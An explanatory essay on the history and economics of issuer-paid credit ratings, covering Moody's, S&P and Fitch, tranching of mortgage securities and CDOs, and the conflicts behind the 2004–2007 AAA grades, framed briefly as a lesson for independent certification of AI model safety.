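# Issuer-paid credit ratings before 2008, and what they suggest about certifying the safety of AI

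## What a credit rating is, and how issuers came to pay for it (1909–2000)

A credit rating is a published opinion, expressed as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Between 2004 and 2007 they gave high grades to many securities built from American home loans, which then failed in large numbers. *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"* (Hunt, 2009) reports that about 200 collateralized debt obligations (claims on pools of other debts, here largely mortgage debts), with a face value of $220 billion, defaulted between October 2007 and July 2008. They made up 36 per cent of all such obligations backed by American asset-backed securities. Most of these early defaults occurred under clauses triggered by downgrades, with missed payments expected later. It is puzzling that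 the agencies rated these securities so highly when their income depended on public trust in their ratings. The sellers of the securities chose the agencies and paid them. An AI developer that wants outsiders to vouch for a model's safety faces a similar choice about who will do it and who will pay.

### Bonds, grades and certification

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, called the issuer, may be a company, a city or a national government. It promises to pay interest on fixed dates and repay the loan at the end, and it defaults if it fails to pay in full and on time.

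The law professor Frank Partnoy wrote the best-known critique of the agencies from before the crisis. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, works through the sum that any lender has to do. Someone asks to borrow $100 for a year at 10 per cent. The lender's own money costs 5 per cent, the chance of default is one in ten, and the lender expects to recover $50 if default comes. The expected receipts are

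0.9 × $110 + 0.1 × $50 = $104,

against a cost of $105, so the lender should refuse. The loan breaks even only at an interest rate of about 11.1 per cent. If the chance of default is one in a hundred instead, the same sum gives a break-even rate of about 5.6 per cent. The lender knows what its money costs and what rate the borrower has promised, but has to guess at the chance of default and the amount it would recover. A sound borrower that can prove its soundness therefore saves more than five percentage points of interest, and a rating is a way of proving it.

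The scale has barely changed since the 1920s. Agencies subdivide most grades with a plus or minus sign or, at Moody's, a number.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Highest quality |
| AA | Aa | High quality |
| A | A | Strong capacity to pay |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate capacity to pay; the lowest "investment grade" |
| BB | Ba | Likely to repay, with continuing uncertainty; the highest "speculative" or "junk" grade |
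| B | B | High risk |
| CCC and below | Caa and below | Close to default, or in it |

The line between BBB and BB matters more than any other on the scale, because regulators and investment funds have based so many rules on it.

The grades ranked debts by risk. The agencies did not attach a stated probability of default to each letter, and they stressed that their judgement was qualitative. Partnoy cites a study of the years 1900 to 1943 in which debt that Moody's had graded Aaa defaulted at a rate of 10 per cent and debt graded Ba at over 40 per cent. The ranking was right, but nobody could have known from the symbol Aaa to expect one default in ten, and a grade is hard to prove wrong when it has no stated probability.

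Investors rely on credit ratings mostly because checking an issuer's finances themselves would cost too much. The issuer knows its own finances better than any outsider does, and if buyers cannot tell good borrowers from bad, they will charge all of them a rate that suits the average, which penalises the good ones. A thousand investors could each send an accountant, but they would be paying a thousand times for the same answer. One specialist can investigate once and publish the result. This is certification, an expert's judgement that others rely on because they cannot cheaply examine the quality themselves. It saves money, but it leaves the people who rely on the judgement poorly placed to notice when it becomes unreliable.

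### From manuals for investors to fees from issuers

American credit reporting began with merchants. Lewis Tappan, a silk dealer whose business failed in the crisis of 1837, had kept careful files on his customers, which other merchants wanted. In 1841 he founded an agency to sell such information. John Moody, a Wall Street analyst, applied the idea to bonds. His *Analysis of Railroad Investments* of 1909 reduced a large body of railway statistics to one symbol for each bond. A Wall Street veteran told him there was no money in it and that he should trade on what he knew. Moody had no capital to trade with and thought he would do better selling his knowledge in a book.

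He was right, and competitors followed: Poor's Publishing Company in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 (the two merged in 1941 to form S&P) and Fitch in 1924. Investors paid for the ratings by subscribing to thick manuals. Issuers disliked the intrusion, and some tried to influence their ratings even before they began paying for them. By one report from the period, which Partnoy repeats, a bank offered Moody's options on stock in return for a better grade.

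Regulators then began to use the manuals in their rules. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, ruled that banks could carry bonds graded BBB or better in their accounts at cost but had to write down the value of lower ones. In February 1936 the Comptroller forbade banks to buy bonds of a speculative character, as "recognized rating manuals" defined the term. More than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 publicly traded issues failed this test. The Missouri Bankers Association protested that nothing in the agencies' record justified handing them such a decision. In a speech that May, the Comptroller told critics that responsibility still lay with each bank's directors and that he did not intend to delegate it. But bonds below BBB had become almost impossible to sell to banks. Agencies had until then graded bonds after issue, and issuers now had a reason to want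 the grade beforehand. Insurance and pension regulators wrote similar rules over the following decades, according to *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies* from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours lighter regulation.

None of this made the agencies rich at first, because few companies defaulted in the 1940s and 1950s, bond prices were steady, and hardly anyone needed a warning. In the 1960s each agency still had only a few analysts and earned most of its money from selling research reports.

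In January 1968 the *New York Times* reported that S&P would start charging issuers for its ratings of municipal bonds. Asked whether this might create a conflict of interest, an S&P vice president said it would not. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2012), a lecture by an economist at New York University, recounts the exchange. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. By the late 1990s issuers supplied about 95 per cent of the agencies' revenue, and the usual fee was 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of a bond's face value, or $20,000 to $30,000 on an issue of $100 million.

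The usual explanation for the switch to charging issuers is that ratings were easy to copy. A rating is a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and the seller can hardly keep it from people who have not paid. Subscribers could always read a grade out over the telephone, but the photocopier let them pass on the whole manual, and White says fear of this motivated the agencies. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, add a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, which is that buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. Charging the issuer avoids both problems. Everyone can read the grade for free, and the issuer passes the fee on to investors by paying them slightly less interest. Sangiorgi and Spatt see another advantage in charging issuers,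 because an agency that depends on subscriptions profits from keeping its knowledge out of market prices.

But copying alone cannot explain why issuers began to pay, because a grade was nearly as easy to repeat in 1909 as in 1970. The legal scholar Chunping Bush lists other causes in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* (2022). Bush writes that subscriptions brought in too little to cover a market that was growing larger and more complicated, and that the new arrangement gave agencies access to issuers' confidential figures. The second cause is less convincing because, by Partnoy's account, companies were already showing agency staff unpublished information in the 1920s, when investors paid for ratings.

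Issuers also had their own reasons to pay for ratings. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad defaulted on $82 million of short-term notes, and investors who had been casual about credit quality began asking for closer research. The rules of the 1930s were also still in force, so a company that wanted banks to buy its bonds needed a grade of BBB or better, and would have had reason to pay for one whether or not the grade was informative. The photocopier, the Penn Central default and the new fees all arrived within a few years of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate. Statistical studies of how the switch to issuer fees affected the grades came only decades later.

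### Official recognition

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied the knot tighter in 1975. It wanted brokerage firms to hold capital in proportion to the risk of their bonds. The device was a "haircut", a percentage that a firm must knock off the market value of each bond when it adds up its capital, and the SEC decided to set the haircut by the bond's rating. That raised the question of whose ratings would count. The Mercatus Center describes what the SEC feared: a bogus firm might set up in business, promise AAA to any company that rewarded it and DDD to any that did not, and a broker might then claim that such grades were "recognized". So the SEC created a category, the Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization or NRSRO, and placed Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. (Partnoy dates the step to 1973, citing the SEC's notice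 of the proposed rule.)

The SEC had foreseen that issuers could corrupt the agencies that rated them, and its safeguard was to admit only established names. Other regulators adopted the category, and over the next 25 years the SEC admitted four more firms: Duff & Phelps in 1982, McCarthy, Crisanti & Maffei in 1983, the British agency IBCA in 1991 and Thomson BankWatch in 1992. It published no criteria for admission and gave no reasons when it refused. All four later disappeared through mergers, and by the end of 2000 only the original three agencies were still recognised.

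### The argument from reputation

Issuers now chose the agencies, paid them, and could take their business elsewhere. Most scholars and regulators who considered this arrangement before 2008 argued that it was not a serious problem.

The argument starts from the claim that ratings sell only if people believe them. An issuer buys a rating to borrow more cheaply, and a rating that investors ignore saves it no money. The agencies described themselves this way. S&P wrote in the 1980s that it had no official powers, only a right to express opinions, and that "credibility is fragile". A president of Moody's told a journalist in 1995 that his firm was "in the integrity business". The law professor Jonathan Macey wrote in 1998 that agencies could charge fees only because the public trusted the integrity of their ratings.

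The next claim is that rating errors become visible. Investors can see whether a bond defaults, and the agencies publish past default rates for each grade. Analysts at banks and funds also study the same companies. Most American bonds carry two ratings, so investors can usually compare a careless or indulgent grade with another. In 1990 Moody's and S&P gave the same grade in 64 per cent of some 1,400 cases, which left about 500 disagreements for investors to look into.

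The last step in the argument is the claim that no single issuer's fee is worth losing investors' trust. In the first nine months of 1999, the division of McGraw-Hill that housed S&P made an operating profit of $282 million. A fee of $30,000 is about one ten-thousandth of that, and an agency that sold a false grade for such a fee would be risking its whole business. Partnoy quotes a 1763 lecture in which Adam Smith made the general point that a dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating on one of them.

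Defenders concluded that fear of losing its reputation would keep an agency accurate, and that regulation could only add cost. Steven Schwarcz, another law professor, wrote in 2002 that the historical data confirmed that this motive was sufficient. Hunt presents the passage as typical of the defenders' view.

For corporate bonds this was a reasonable thing to believe. White, a critic of the agencies' privileges, explains why charging issuers caused so little trouble between 1970 and 1999. There were thousands of corporate and government issuers, so an agency had little to lose if an unhappy one left. The issuers were fairly transparent and their bonds were simple, so other analysts could easily spot a mistaken grade, "accidental, or otherwise", as White puts it, and the agencies knew this. Rosa Abrantes-Metz, an economist who spoke in the same webinar, noted that Moody's average grades had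 fallen since 1970 and that fewer companies held its top grade than forty years before. One would not expect this if Moody's had been selling favourable grades.

But every part of that explanation depends on a particular kind of market. Smith had added, in the same lecture, that cheating is more tempting between people who rarely trade with each other, since a single swindle may earn them more than a damaged name would cost. The argument holds where there are many small customers and the goods are familiar enough for mistakes to show. An agency's record also covers only the kinds of debt it has graded before. Hunt's main objection, made after the crisis, was that an agency has no reputation to lose on a product that nobody has rated yet. The defenders of the 1990s seldom spelled out these conditions, perhaps because ordinary bonds so plainly met them.

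### Partnoy's objection: a licence for sale

Nine years before the worst of the crisis, Partnoy disputed the argument's claim that ratings sell only if people believe them. Since the mid-1970s the agencies had grown enormously and earned operating margins of nearly 30 per cent, yet the information in their ratings seemed increasingly out of date. One study he cites looked at 207 changes in corporate ratings between 1950 and 1972 and found that they reflected information that share prices had absorbed about a year and a half earlier. In the 1990s, sudden defaults and downgrades, including Orange County's in California, had caught the agencies out. Partnoy also saw nothing in the agencies' methods that competitors lacked or that would explain where any special insight came from. At S&P, an analyst met the issuer, took about three weeks to write a report, and presented it to a committee of up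 to ten people, who voted in private.

He answered that the agencies had moved into a different business, selling what he called regulatory licences. By this he meant the ability of a private firm, in place of the regulator, to decide how a legal rule applies to someone. An investment-grade rating lets a bank buy the bond, reduces the capital that a broker must hold against it, and allows the issuer to register it on a shorter form. These advantages are worth money even if the rating contains no new information.

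Partnoy explains the mechanism with an analogy to meat grading. A private company inspects and grades meat. Shoppers follow its grades because they have proved accurate, and if the company started passing bad meat, they would stop paying attention and it would lose its income. Now suppose the Department of Agriculture orders that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, which only a few approved companies may award. Those companies can raise their prices, since nobody may buy meat without the seal and newcomers cannot easily enter the market. They also no longer need to worry much about what shoppers think, because shoppers can buy only sealed meat, even if the companies put the seal on meat bulked out with fat and filler. The companies now need to satisfy the department instead, and it may be slow to notice that the grades have become unreliable.

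He found the same pattern in the history. On his reading, the agencies twice became more important just after their forecasts had failed, in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, and both times regulators had recently written ratings into their rules. He proposed replacing ratings in regulation with credit spreads. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand on a bond over a government bond of the same length. If a company pays 8 per cent when the Treasury pays 6, its spread is two percentage points. Spreads change daily, and nobody has to pay an agency for them.

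The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Both waves of rule-making followed financial crises, and crises increase demand for credit information anyway. Partnoy says this happened after the crisis of 1837, which led to the first credit agency without any help from regulators. The 1936 rules also stayed in force through the 1940s and 1950s, when the agencies did poorly, so a licence alone did not make them prosper. Partnoy would reply that those early rules named no particular agencies and so gave none of them market power, which came only with the NRSRO category. But in 1995 Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, publicly urged regulators to stop using ratings and called the practice a "chronic sickness" of the business. If Moody's lived by selling licences, it had good reason to keep quiet. Partnoy admits that this is odd and guesses that Moody's expected to do well without the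 privilege and feared that keeping it would bring more regulation.

Partnoy's argument is hard to test directly. Bond prices move when an agency changes a grade, but White notes that this could mean either that investors have learned something or only that some of them are no longer allowed to hold the bond. He considers conclusive evidence hard to find either way. He also quotes two texts that support Partnoy's point. A federal regulation forbids insured state savings associations to hold corporate bonds below investment grade, while the disclaimer at the foot of S&P's ratings tells users not to rely on them "in making any investment decision".

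Partnoy's thesis weakens the defenders' argument even if rules create only part of the demand for ratings. An agency that loses some of investors' trust can still keep the income from that part, so the penalty the defenders relied on is smaller. The thesis does not by itself predict that ratings will be too high, since an agency with a captive market might just as well grow lazy.

### Three ways for a paid certifier to fail

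When a AAA bond defaults, its rating was wrong in some sense, but no one can tell from the default alone what went wrong at the agency.

A rating that proves wrong may have been an honest error, in which the agency applied its standards and events turned out differently. In 1929 all four rating agencies gave their highest grade to a Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific railroad bond due in 1988, and by 1934 it was in default. No railroad was paying them for ratings then. Even a sound method can miss an event as large as the Depression, which hardly anyone else had foreseen.

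Or the agency may have put in too little effort. Investigation costs a certifier money, and the people who rely on its findings cannot see how much investigating it did. Partnoy reports that the agencies did not independently verify what issuers told them. In 1986 S&P's industrial group had 40 professionals to follow about 1,250 borrowers, more than 30 each. Ratings from such an office will tend to be out of date and based on whatever the issuer chose to disclose, even if nobody there favours the issuer.

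Inflation is a different kind of error, in which the agency gives a higher grade than its own evidence or published standards support. It always favours the customer, and someone at the agency is in a position to know about it. The bank that offered stock options to Moody's was trying to buy an inflated rating.

All of these can leave investors with the same losses, but they call for different remedies. Honest error calls for better methods and more humility about them. Inspection or liability for negligence might correct too little effort. These remedies do little about a firm that knows the right answer and has a reason to give another, which is why so much of the later research tried to distinguish inflation from mistake. In practice the causes overlap. Abrantes-Metz, who thought that the agencies had mainly made the same mistake about house prices as everyone else, gave an example. Suppose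 that an agency's model requires a cushion of 10 per cent against losses before a mortgage security deserves AAA, and a rival accepts 9.9 per cent. The model is only an approximation and 9.9 per cent is still a large cushion, so the agency may not argue hard for the last tenth of a point if holding out means losing the whole market. An analyst who gives way may sincerely believe that he has made a reasonable judgement under uncertainty.

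## How mortgage loans were turned into AAA securities (2000–2007)

The debt in Abrantes-Metz's example is repaid from home borrowers' monthly payments rather than by a company. An investment bank, known as the arranger, buys thousands of home loans and sells claims on those payments. Unlike a railroad selling bonds in 1909, the arranger can choose the size of the cushion against losses and so, within limits, the grade that the claims will receive.

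Since the 1970s investors had bought packaged home loans mostly through Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Ginnie Mae, housing-finance bodies with federal backing that set limits on the size and quality of the loans they accepted. Wall Street banks packaged loans that fell outside those limits, including subprime loans, made to people with poor credit histories, and "Alt-A" loans, made to people with good histories but often without proof of income. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reports that subprime lending rose from $190 billion in 2001 to $600 billion in 2006, and Alt-A lending from $60 billion to $400 billion. The value of new subprime securities rose from 46 per cent of new subprime lending in 2001 to 75 per cent in 2006, so lenders were keeping a shrinking share of the risk.

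### Pooling, tranching and the order of losses

The arranger first moves the loans into a special purpose vehicle, a legal shell that keeps them separate from the bank's own finances. If the shell then sold identical shares in the pool, every investor would receive the same fraction of each payment and bear the same fraction of each loss. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, point out that such shares would deserve only the loans' average rating. Pooling spreads the risk of any one borrower, but it cannot by itself turn loans to risky borrowers into a AAA security.

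In tranching, the shell issues several ranked classes of debt, called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up. Income goes to the top tranche first, then to those below it in order.

Coval and colleagues show the effect with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The shell pools them and issues a junior and a senior claim of $1 each. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior one fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 1 per cent of the time and the junior one 19 per cent. Those chances add up to 20 per cent, the same as for the two original bonds, so tranching has moved the risk without removing any. With a third bond in the pool, the three claims fail 0.1, 2.8 and 27.1 per cent of the time, so two-thirds of the debt is safer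 than any of the original bonds.

A residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS) applies this to a pool of home loans and divides the pool into much thinner slices. The slides *7 Deadly Frictions in Subprime Mortgage Securitization*, which draw on Ashcraft and Schuermann's study, list the bottom tranches of one subprime deal. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Tranche | S&P grade | Share of the deal | Losses begin when the pool has lost | Nothing is left when the pool has lost |
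|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-6 | A- | 1.55% | 6.55% | 8.10% |
| M-7 | BBB+ | 1.40% | 5.15% | 6.55% |
| M-8 | BBB | 1.25% | 3.90% | 5.15% |
| M-9 | BBB- | 0.80% | 3.10% | 3.90% |
| B-1 | BB+ | 0.70% | 2.40% | 3.10% |
| B-2 | BB | 1.00% | 1.40% | 2.40% |
| X | unrated | 1.40% | 0% | 1.40% |

The other 92 per cent of the deal ranked above these tranches. M-9, the lowest tranche with an investment-grade rating, was extremely thin. If selling a repossessed house recovered half of the loan, M-9 would lose nothing if 6 per cent of the loans defaulted and everything if 8 per cent did. In practice it could withstand slightly more defaults, because the loans paid more interest than the tranches did and the surplus absorbed some losses. By contrast, holders of a corporate bond with the same rating usually recover something after a default.

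### Pooling the lower tranches again

Arrangers then collected the lower tranches of many RMBS deals and put them through the same process to create collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Some CDOs held corporate loans, but those that mattered most in the crisis held pieces of mortgage securities.

The two-bond example shows why anyone would do this. An issuer can combine two of the junior claims that fail 19 per cent of the time, from separate pools, and issue a new junior and a new senior claim against them. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old ones do, which happens 3.6 per cent of the time if all defaults are independent. It is therefore much safer than the original bonds, even though it is backed only by junior claims. Coval and colleagues cite Moody's figures showing that CDOs built from other structured securities grew from 2.6 per cent of the total in 1998 to 55 per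 cent in 2006.

Worldwide CDO issuance rose from $157 billion in 2004 to $272 billion in 2005 and $552 billion in 2006, then slipped to $503 billion in 2007, according to industry figures in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009). *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examines 534 mortgage-related CDOs, all of them insured by two specialist firms. On average, 70 per cent of their holdings were RMBS or similar claims on home equity loans, and another 19 per cent were tranches of other CDOs that were also backed by housing debt. About three-quarters traced back to mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. Pools that seemed to hold many different securities therefore depended largely on American houses bought or refinanced within the same two years.

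The profit came from the difference between what the pool earned and what the tranches paid investors. One deal in the 2009 paper was Octagon Investment Partners V, a CDO of corporate loans. Its $300 million portfolio had an average rating in the BB range and was expected to earn about 3.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. The AAA tranche, which made up 79 per cent of the deal, paid investors 0.6 points above the same benchmark, while the BBB tranche paid 3 points above it. Each million dollars the arranger moved from the BBB tranche to the AAA tranche therefore saved $24,000 a year in interest.

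### What the agency's model took in

To grade a tranche, an agency has to estimate how likely losses are to reach it. The estimate requires the chance that each loan defaults, the recovery (the share of the money that comes back after a default), and the correlation between defaults. A correlation of zero means that one loan's default carries no information about another's, and a correlation of one means that identical loans all default together or not at all. Tranche grades depended heavily on correlation, which agencies had been able to ignore when they graded companies one at a time, as Coval and colleagues note.

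The standard method was to simulate losses on the pool of loans. A computer drew a random number for each loan and counted the loan as defaulted if the number fell below a cut-off. The cut-off was set so that the loan defaulted in, say, 5 per cent of runs. The draws were linked, so a low number for one loan made low numbers for the others more likely. Repeating this thousands of times produced a loss distribution, which showed how often the pool lost each possible amount. Moody's, S&P and Fitch all supplied CDO-rating software that used versions of this method.

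Benmelech and Dlugosz describe how S&P used the simulated distribution of defaults to decide how much of a CDO of corporate loans could be rated AAA. S&P started with the default rate that its data implied for a AAA corporate bond of the same maturity, which was 0.14 per cent for seven years. It then found the level of defaults that the pool would exceed no more than 0.14 per cent of the time. For the median AAA tranche they studied, that level was 41 per cent of the pool. The equivalent levels were 32 per cent for an A grade and 26 per cent for BBB. The arranger's bank ran its own simulation of the deal's cash flows to show that the tranche would still pay in full if defaults reached the required level. If half of the money is recovered after default, defaults of 41 per cent cause losses of about 20 per cent, so roughly the top 80 per cent of such a deal could be rated AAA.

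An event with a probability of 0.14 per cent happens about once in 700 tries. S&P's records of changes in corporate grades began in 1981, too recently to estimate such a small probability directly, so the result depended on the assumptions. Until late 2005, S&P assumed a correlation of 0.30 between companies in the same industry and zero between companies in different industries. In December 2005 it changed these to 0.15 and 0.05. Benmelech and Dlugosz warn that even small changes of this kind can greatly alter the estimated chance of extreme losses, the only part of the distribution that matters to a AAA tranche.

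For subprime RMBS the agencies also estimated a loss distribution and then simulated the cash flows. Ashcraft and Schuermann say this differed from corporate rating in relying more on models and less on an analyst's judgement, and in using an explicit forecast of the economy. Because of the forecast, the required cushion shrank when the housing market improved, so deals made near the top of a boom carried the least protection.

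In March 2007, Fitch's staff told investors on a telephone call how much their ratings depended on the forecast of house prices, according to Robert Rodriguez, who ran the fund manager First Pacific Advisors. He described the call in a speech three months later, which Coval and colleagues quote. Fitch's staff said their model assumed that house prices would keep rising by low to mid single-digit percentages a year, as they had for 50 years. A colleague of Rodriguez asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time. Fitch's staff answered that the model would start to break down, and that it would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period. They said the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. This is one investor's account, but if it is accurate, Fitch's analysts knew which assumption their grades depended on.

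### How a small error grows

A simple example, with invented numbers and independent defaults, shows how two rounds of tranching affect an error in the inputs. A first-round tranche is backed by a pool of ten loans and loses money if three or more of them default. A second-round tranche is backed by ten such tranches, each from a different set of loans, and loses money if two or more of them do.

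| | Each loan defaults | First-round tranche loses money | Second-round tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate as assumed | 5% | about 1.2% | about 0.6% |
| Default rate twice as high | 10% | about 7% | about 15% |
| Increase | 2-fold | 6-fold | 27-fold |

The second-round tranche is the safest asset in the table at a default rate of 5 per cent but the most dangerous at 10 per cent, worse even than the underlying loans. The arithmetic is correct in both rows, and the only error was in the estimate of the default rate.

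Correlation makes this worse. If loans default independently, many are unlikely to default at once. But home loans go bad together when a region loses jobs, or when house prices fall and owners can no longer refinance or sell. The average number of defaults can stay the same while most pools have fewer than expected and a few have many more. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the default rate is 3 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a slump in which it is 23 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, so someone who checked only the average would miss the added risk. But the chance of a loss on the first-round tranche rises from about 1.2 per cent to more than 4 per cent, and on the second-round tranche from 0.6 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, because a slump hits all ten pools at once. In the extreme case, where all the loans default together or not at all, the structuring removes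 no risk and both tranches are exactly as risky as a single loan.

Coval and colleagues simulated a larger version. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, with a correlation of 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting over five years, and investors would recover half its value if it did. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6 per cent of the pool, a middle tranche absorbed the next 6 per cent, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. Measured against Fitch's historical default rates, the senior tranche earned AAA and the middle one BBB-, which is barely investment grade. The economists then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way, and 94 per cent of the new pool earned AAA. When they changed the assumptions, the grades changed as follows.

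| Assumption | Senior tranche of the original bonds | Middle tranche of the second-round CDO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (default 5%, correlation 0.20) | AAA | AAA |
| Default chance 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default chance 10% | A range | below the scale |
| Correlation 0.40 | A range | B range |
| Correlation 0.60 | BBB range | C |

If the underlying bonds had had a 7.5 per cent chance of default instead of 5, they would still have been rated BB, and few of their investors would have noticed much. The same change would have lowered the second-round tranche from AAA to near the bottom of investment grade, partly because the investment grades are so close together. Fitch's ten investment grades, from AAA to BBB-, covered annual default rates from only 0.02 to 0.75 per cent, so a very small misjudgement of risk could move a security several grades.

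The economists chose figures to resemble the market and did not fit them to any actual deal. Their assumption of zero correlation between pools also makes the second-round CDO look safer, since real mortgage pools overlapped in region and year. But the AAA senior tranche made directly from the bonds held up in the simulation. When the chance of default doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, it lost 0.01 per cent of its expected payment, though its grade fell, while the second-round middle tranche lost half. Coval and colleagues regarded mortgage CDOs as second-round products because most of the assets in them had already been tranched once.

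A grade also doesn't show when losses are likely to come. A company can fail in a good year because its managers made mistakes. In a large pool of loans, such individual problems average out, so losses depend mostly on the whole economy. A senior tranche therefore pays in almost every year and fails in a deep recession, when its owners are losing money on their other investments too. This means two securities with the same chance of default can deserve quite different prices. AAA tranches paid somewhat more interest than AAA corporate bonds, which attracted investors who had to hold highly rated securities. Coval and colleagues argue that the extra interest was far too small for the risk, and Ashcraft and Schuermann remark that it should have been a clue.

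### A product designed around the grade

An agency rating a corporate bond in 2005 could draw on decades of default data. Large-scale subprime lending was recent, and Coval and colleagues call the historical data on it scarce. The loans also changed as the market grew, with more of them made on little or no documentation and more borrowers taking a second loan on the same house. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's residential mortgage group from 1995 until 2005, told a Senate hearing that the major agencies had failed to assess adequately the risks of mortgage products introduced in the previous decade (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). Hunt's objection that an agency has no reputation to lose on a new product applies closely to these securities.

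The agencies published their rating criteria, and S&P gave arrangers free copies of its CDO Evaluator program. Its outputs included "excess collateral", the percentage of the assets that the arranger could remove before the deal no longer supported a given grade. An industrial company that wants a better rating has to cut its debts or improve its business. An arranger could try another mix of assets, or a slightly thinner cushion against losses, and run the program again before any rating committee met. Publishing the criteria let investors see how an agency worked and made it harder for the agency to favour one customer over another, but it also let arrangers look for assets that the model treated as safer than they were. If a model underestimates the risk of a certain type of loan, a deal full of such loans will look cheap to build, and arrangers will tend to build it.

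The finished deals were very similar. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied 531 CDOs of corporate loans issued between 2000 and the autumn of 2007. All but one had a AAA tranche, the median AAA share was 73 per cent, and in half of the deals the share was between 68 and 75 per cent. Four combinations of tranche grades accounted for 63 per cent of the deals. In most deals, the underlying loans had an average grade of B+, well below investment grade. The economists found no link between the combination of tranche grades an arranger chose and the quality of the loans in the pool. They suspected that arrangers were using a boilerplate model to get the highest grade at the lowest cost and give investors what they wanted.

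The similar AAA shares in this sample may have an innocent explanation, since most of the pools held the same kinds of loans and had nearly the same limits on what the manager could buy. But Benmelech and Dlugosz reported in 2010 that AAA tranches typically made up 70 to 85 per cent of structured deals, whatever the assets, which is harder to explain. Rules requiring high ratings don't fully explain it. Money market funds, for example, could also hold AA securities, which defaulted hardly more often than AAA ones, yet arrangers made few AA tranches. The economists think that many investors regarded only AAA as safe, and that arrangers worked backwards from the share of AAA they wanted to sell.

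An arranger can honestly make a deal qualify by adding a larger cushion or better loans, so uniformity alone does not prove that the grades were too high. But it does mean that one mistake in a model would be repeated in hundreds of deals. CDOs of corporate loans also used tranching on a large scale, yet by early 2009 they had not been downgraded nearly as much as mortgage CDOs. This suggests that the mortgage assumptions and the repeated repackaging were more to blame than tranching itself.

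### A few large customers

White noted that thousands of companies and governments bought ratings. Structured securities came mainly from a few large investment banks, which brought the agencies one deal after another. A bank that disliked a grade could deprive an agency of dozens of fees in a single year.

Each fee was also larger. The median corporate-loan CDO of 2007 in Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample was worth $500 million. At the ordinary corporate rate of the 1990s, an agency would have earned $100,000 to $150,000 for rating a deal of that size, and the agencies charged a higher rate for structured work. Even at the corporate rate, an agency would have earned at least $3 million a year from a bank that arranged thirty such deals annually. Repackaging added more fees, because the same home loans could produce one fee when they went into an RMBS and another when its lower tranches went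 into a CDO.

Coval and colleagues report that by mid-2007 about 37,000 structured issues in the United States were rated AAA. Roughly 60 per cent of structured products worldwide had that rating, against less than 1 per cent of corporate issues. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating structured products and 32 per cent from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds.

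In 2005 a committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements concluded that the rating agencies' conflict of interest in structured finance was unlikely to differ materially from the one in ordinary bonds. The committee saw no fundamental difference in how the agencies rated the two, and it expected their concern for their reputations to restrain them in both. But in August 2006 someone at S&P wrote an e-mail describing people who had "become so beholden to their top issuers for revenue" that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome". The e-mail is among the exhibits to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010).

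## Inside the agencies: competition for deals and the mass downgrades (2004–2008)

The "Stockholm syndrome" e-mail became public because official investigators obtained the agencies' internal records after the collapse. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations* (2008) contains the earliest findings, from a ten-month examination of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, reported in January 2011 and used Moody's as its main example. In April 2011 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on its two-year investigation of Moody's and S&P. The subcommittee did not study Fitch (Insurance Journal, 2011), so there is much less public evidence about that agency.

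### From the arranger's call to the published grade

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed one mortgage security from the lender to the investors. In 2006 Citigroup bought thousands of home loans from New Century, a subprime lender, and turned them into a security called CMLTI 2006-NC2, worth about $946 million. Four AAA tranches made up 78 per cent of the deal, eleven middle tranches rated from AA+ down to BB made up 21 per cent, and the rest was an unrated piece at the bottom.

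An arranger normally began by sending two or three agencies loan data and a proposed set of tranches. Analysts at each agency ran the data through a model and told the arranger informally what grades the tranches would probably get. The arranger could then hire the agencies whose answers it liked. An agency usually collected its full fee only if it issued a rating, so an agency that was too strict for the arranger earned little or nothing for its work.

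Rating shopping could occur at this point even if every analyst was honest. Suppose three agencies judge in good faith that 76, 78 and 80 per cent of a deal deserves AAA. An arranger that needs one rating will hire the one that said 80. If it needs two, it will hire the two that said 78 and 80, and the deal will have to satisfy the stricter one. Either way, investors never hear about the opinions the arranger did not buy.

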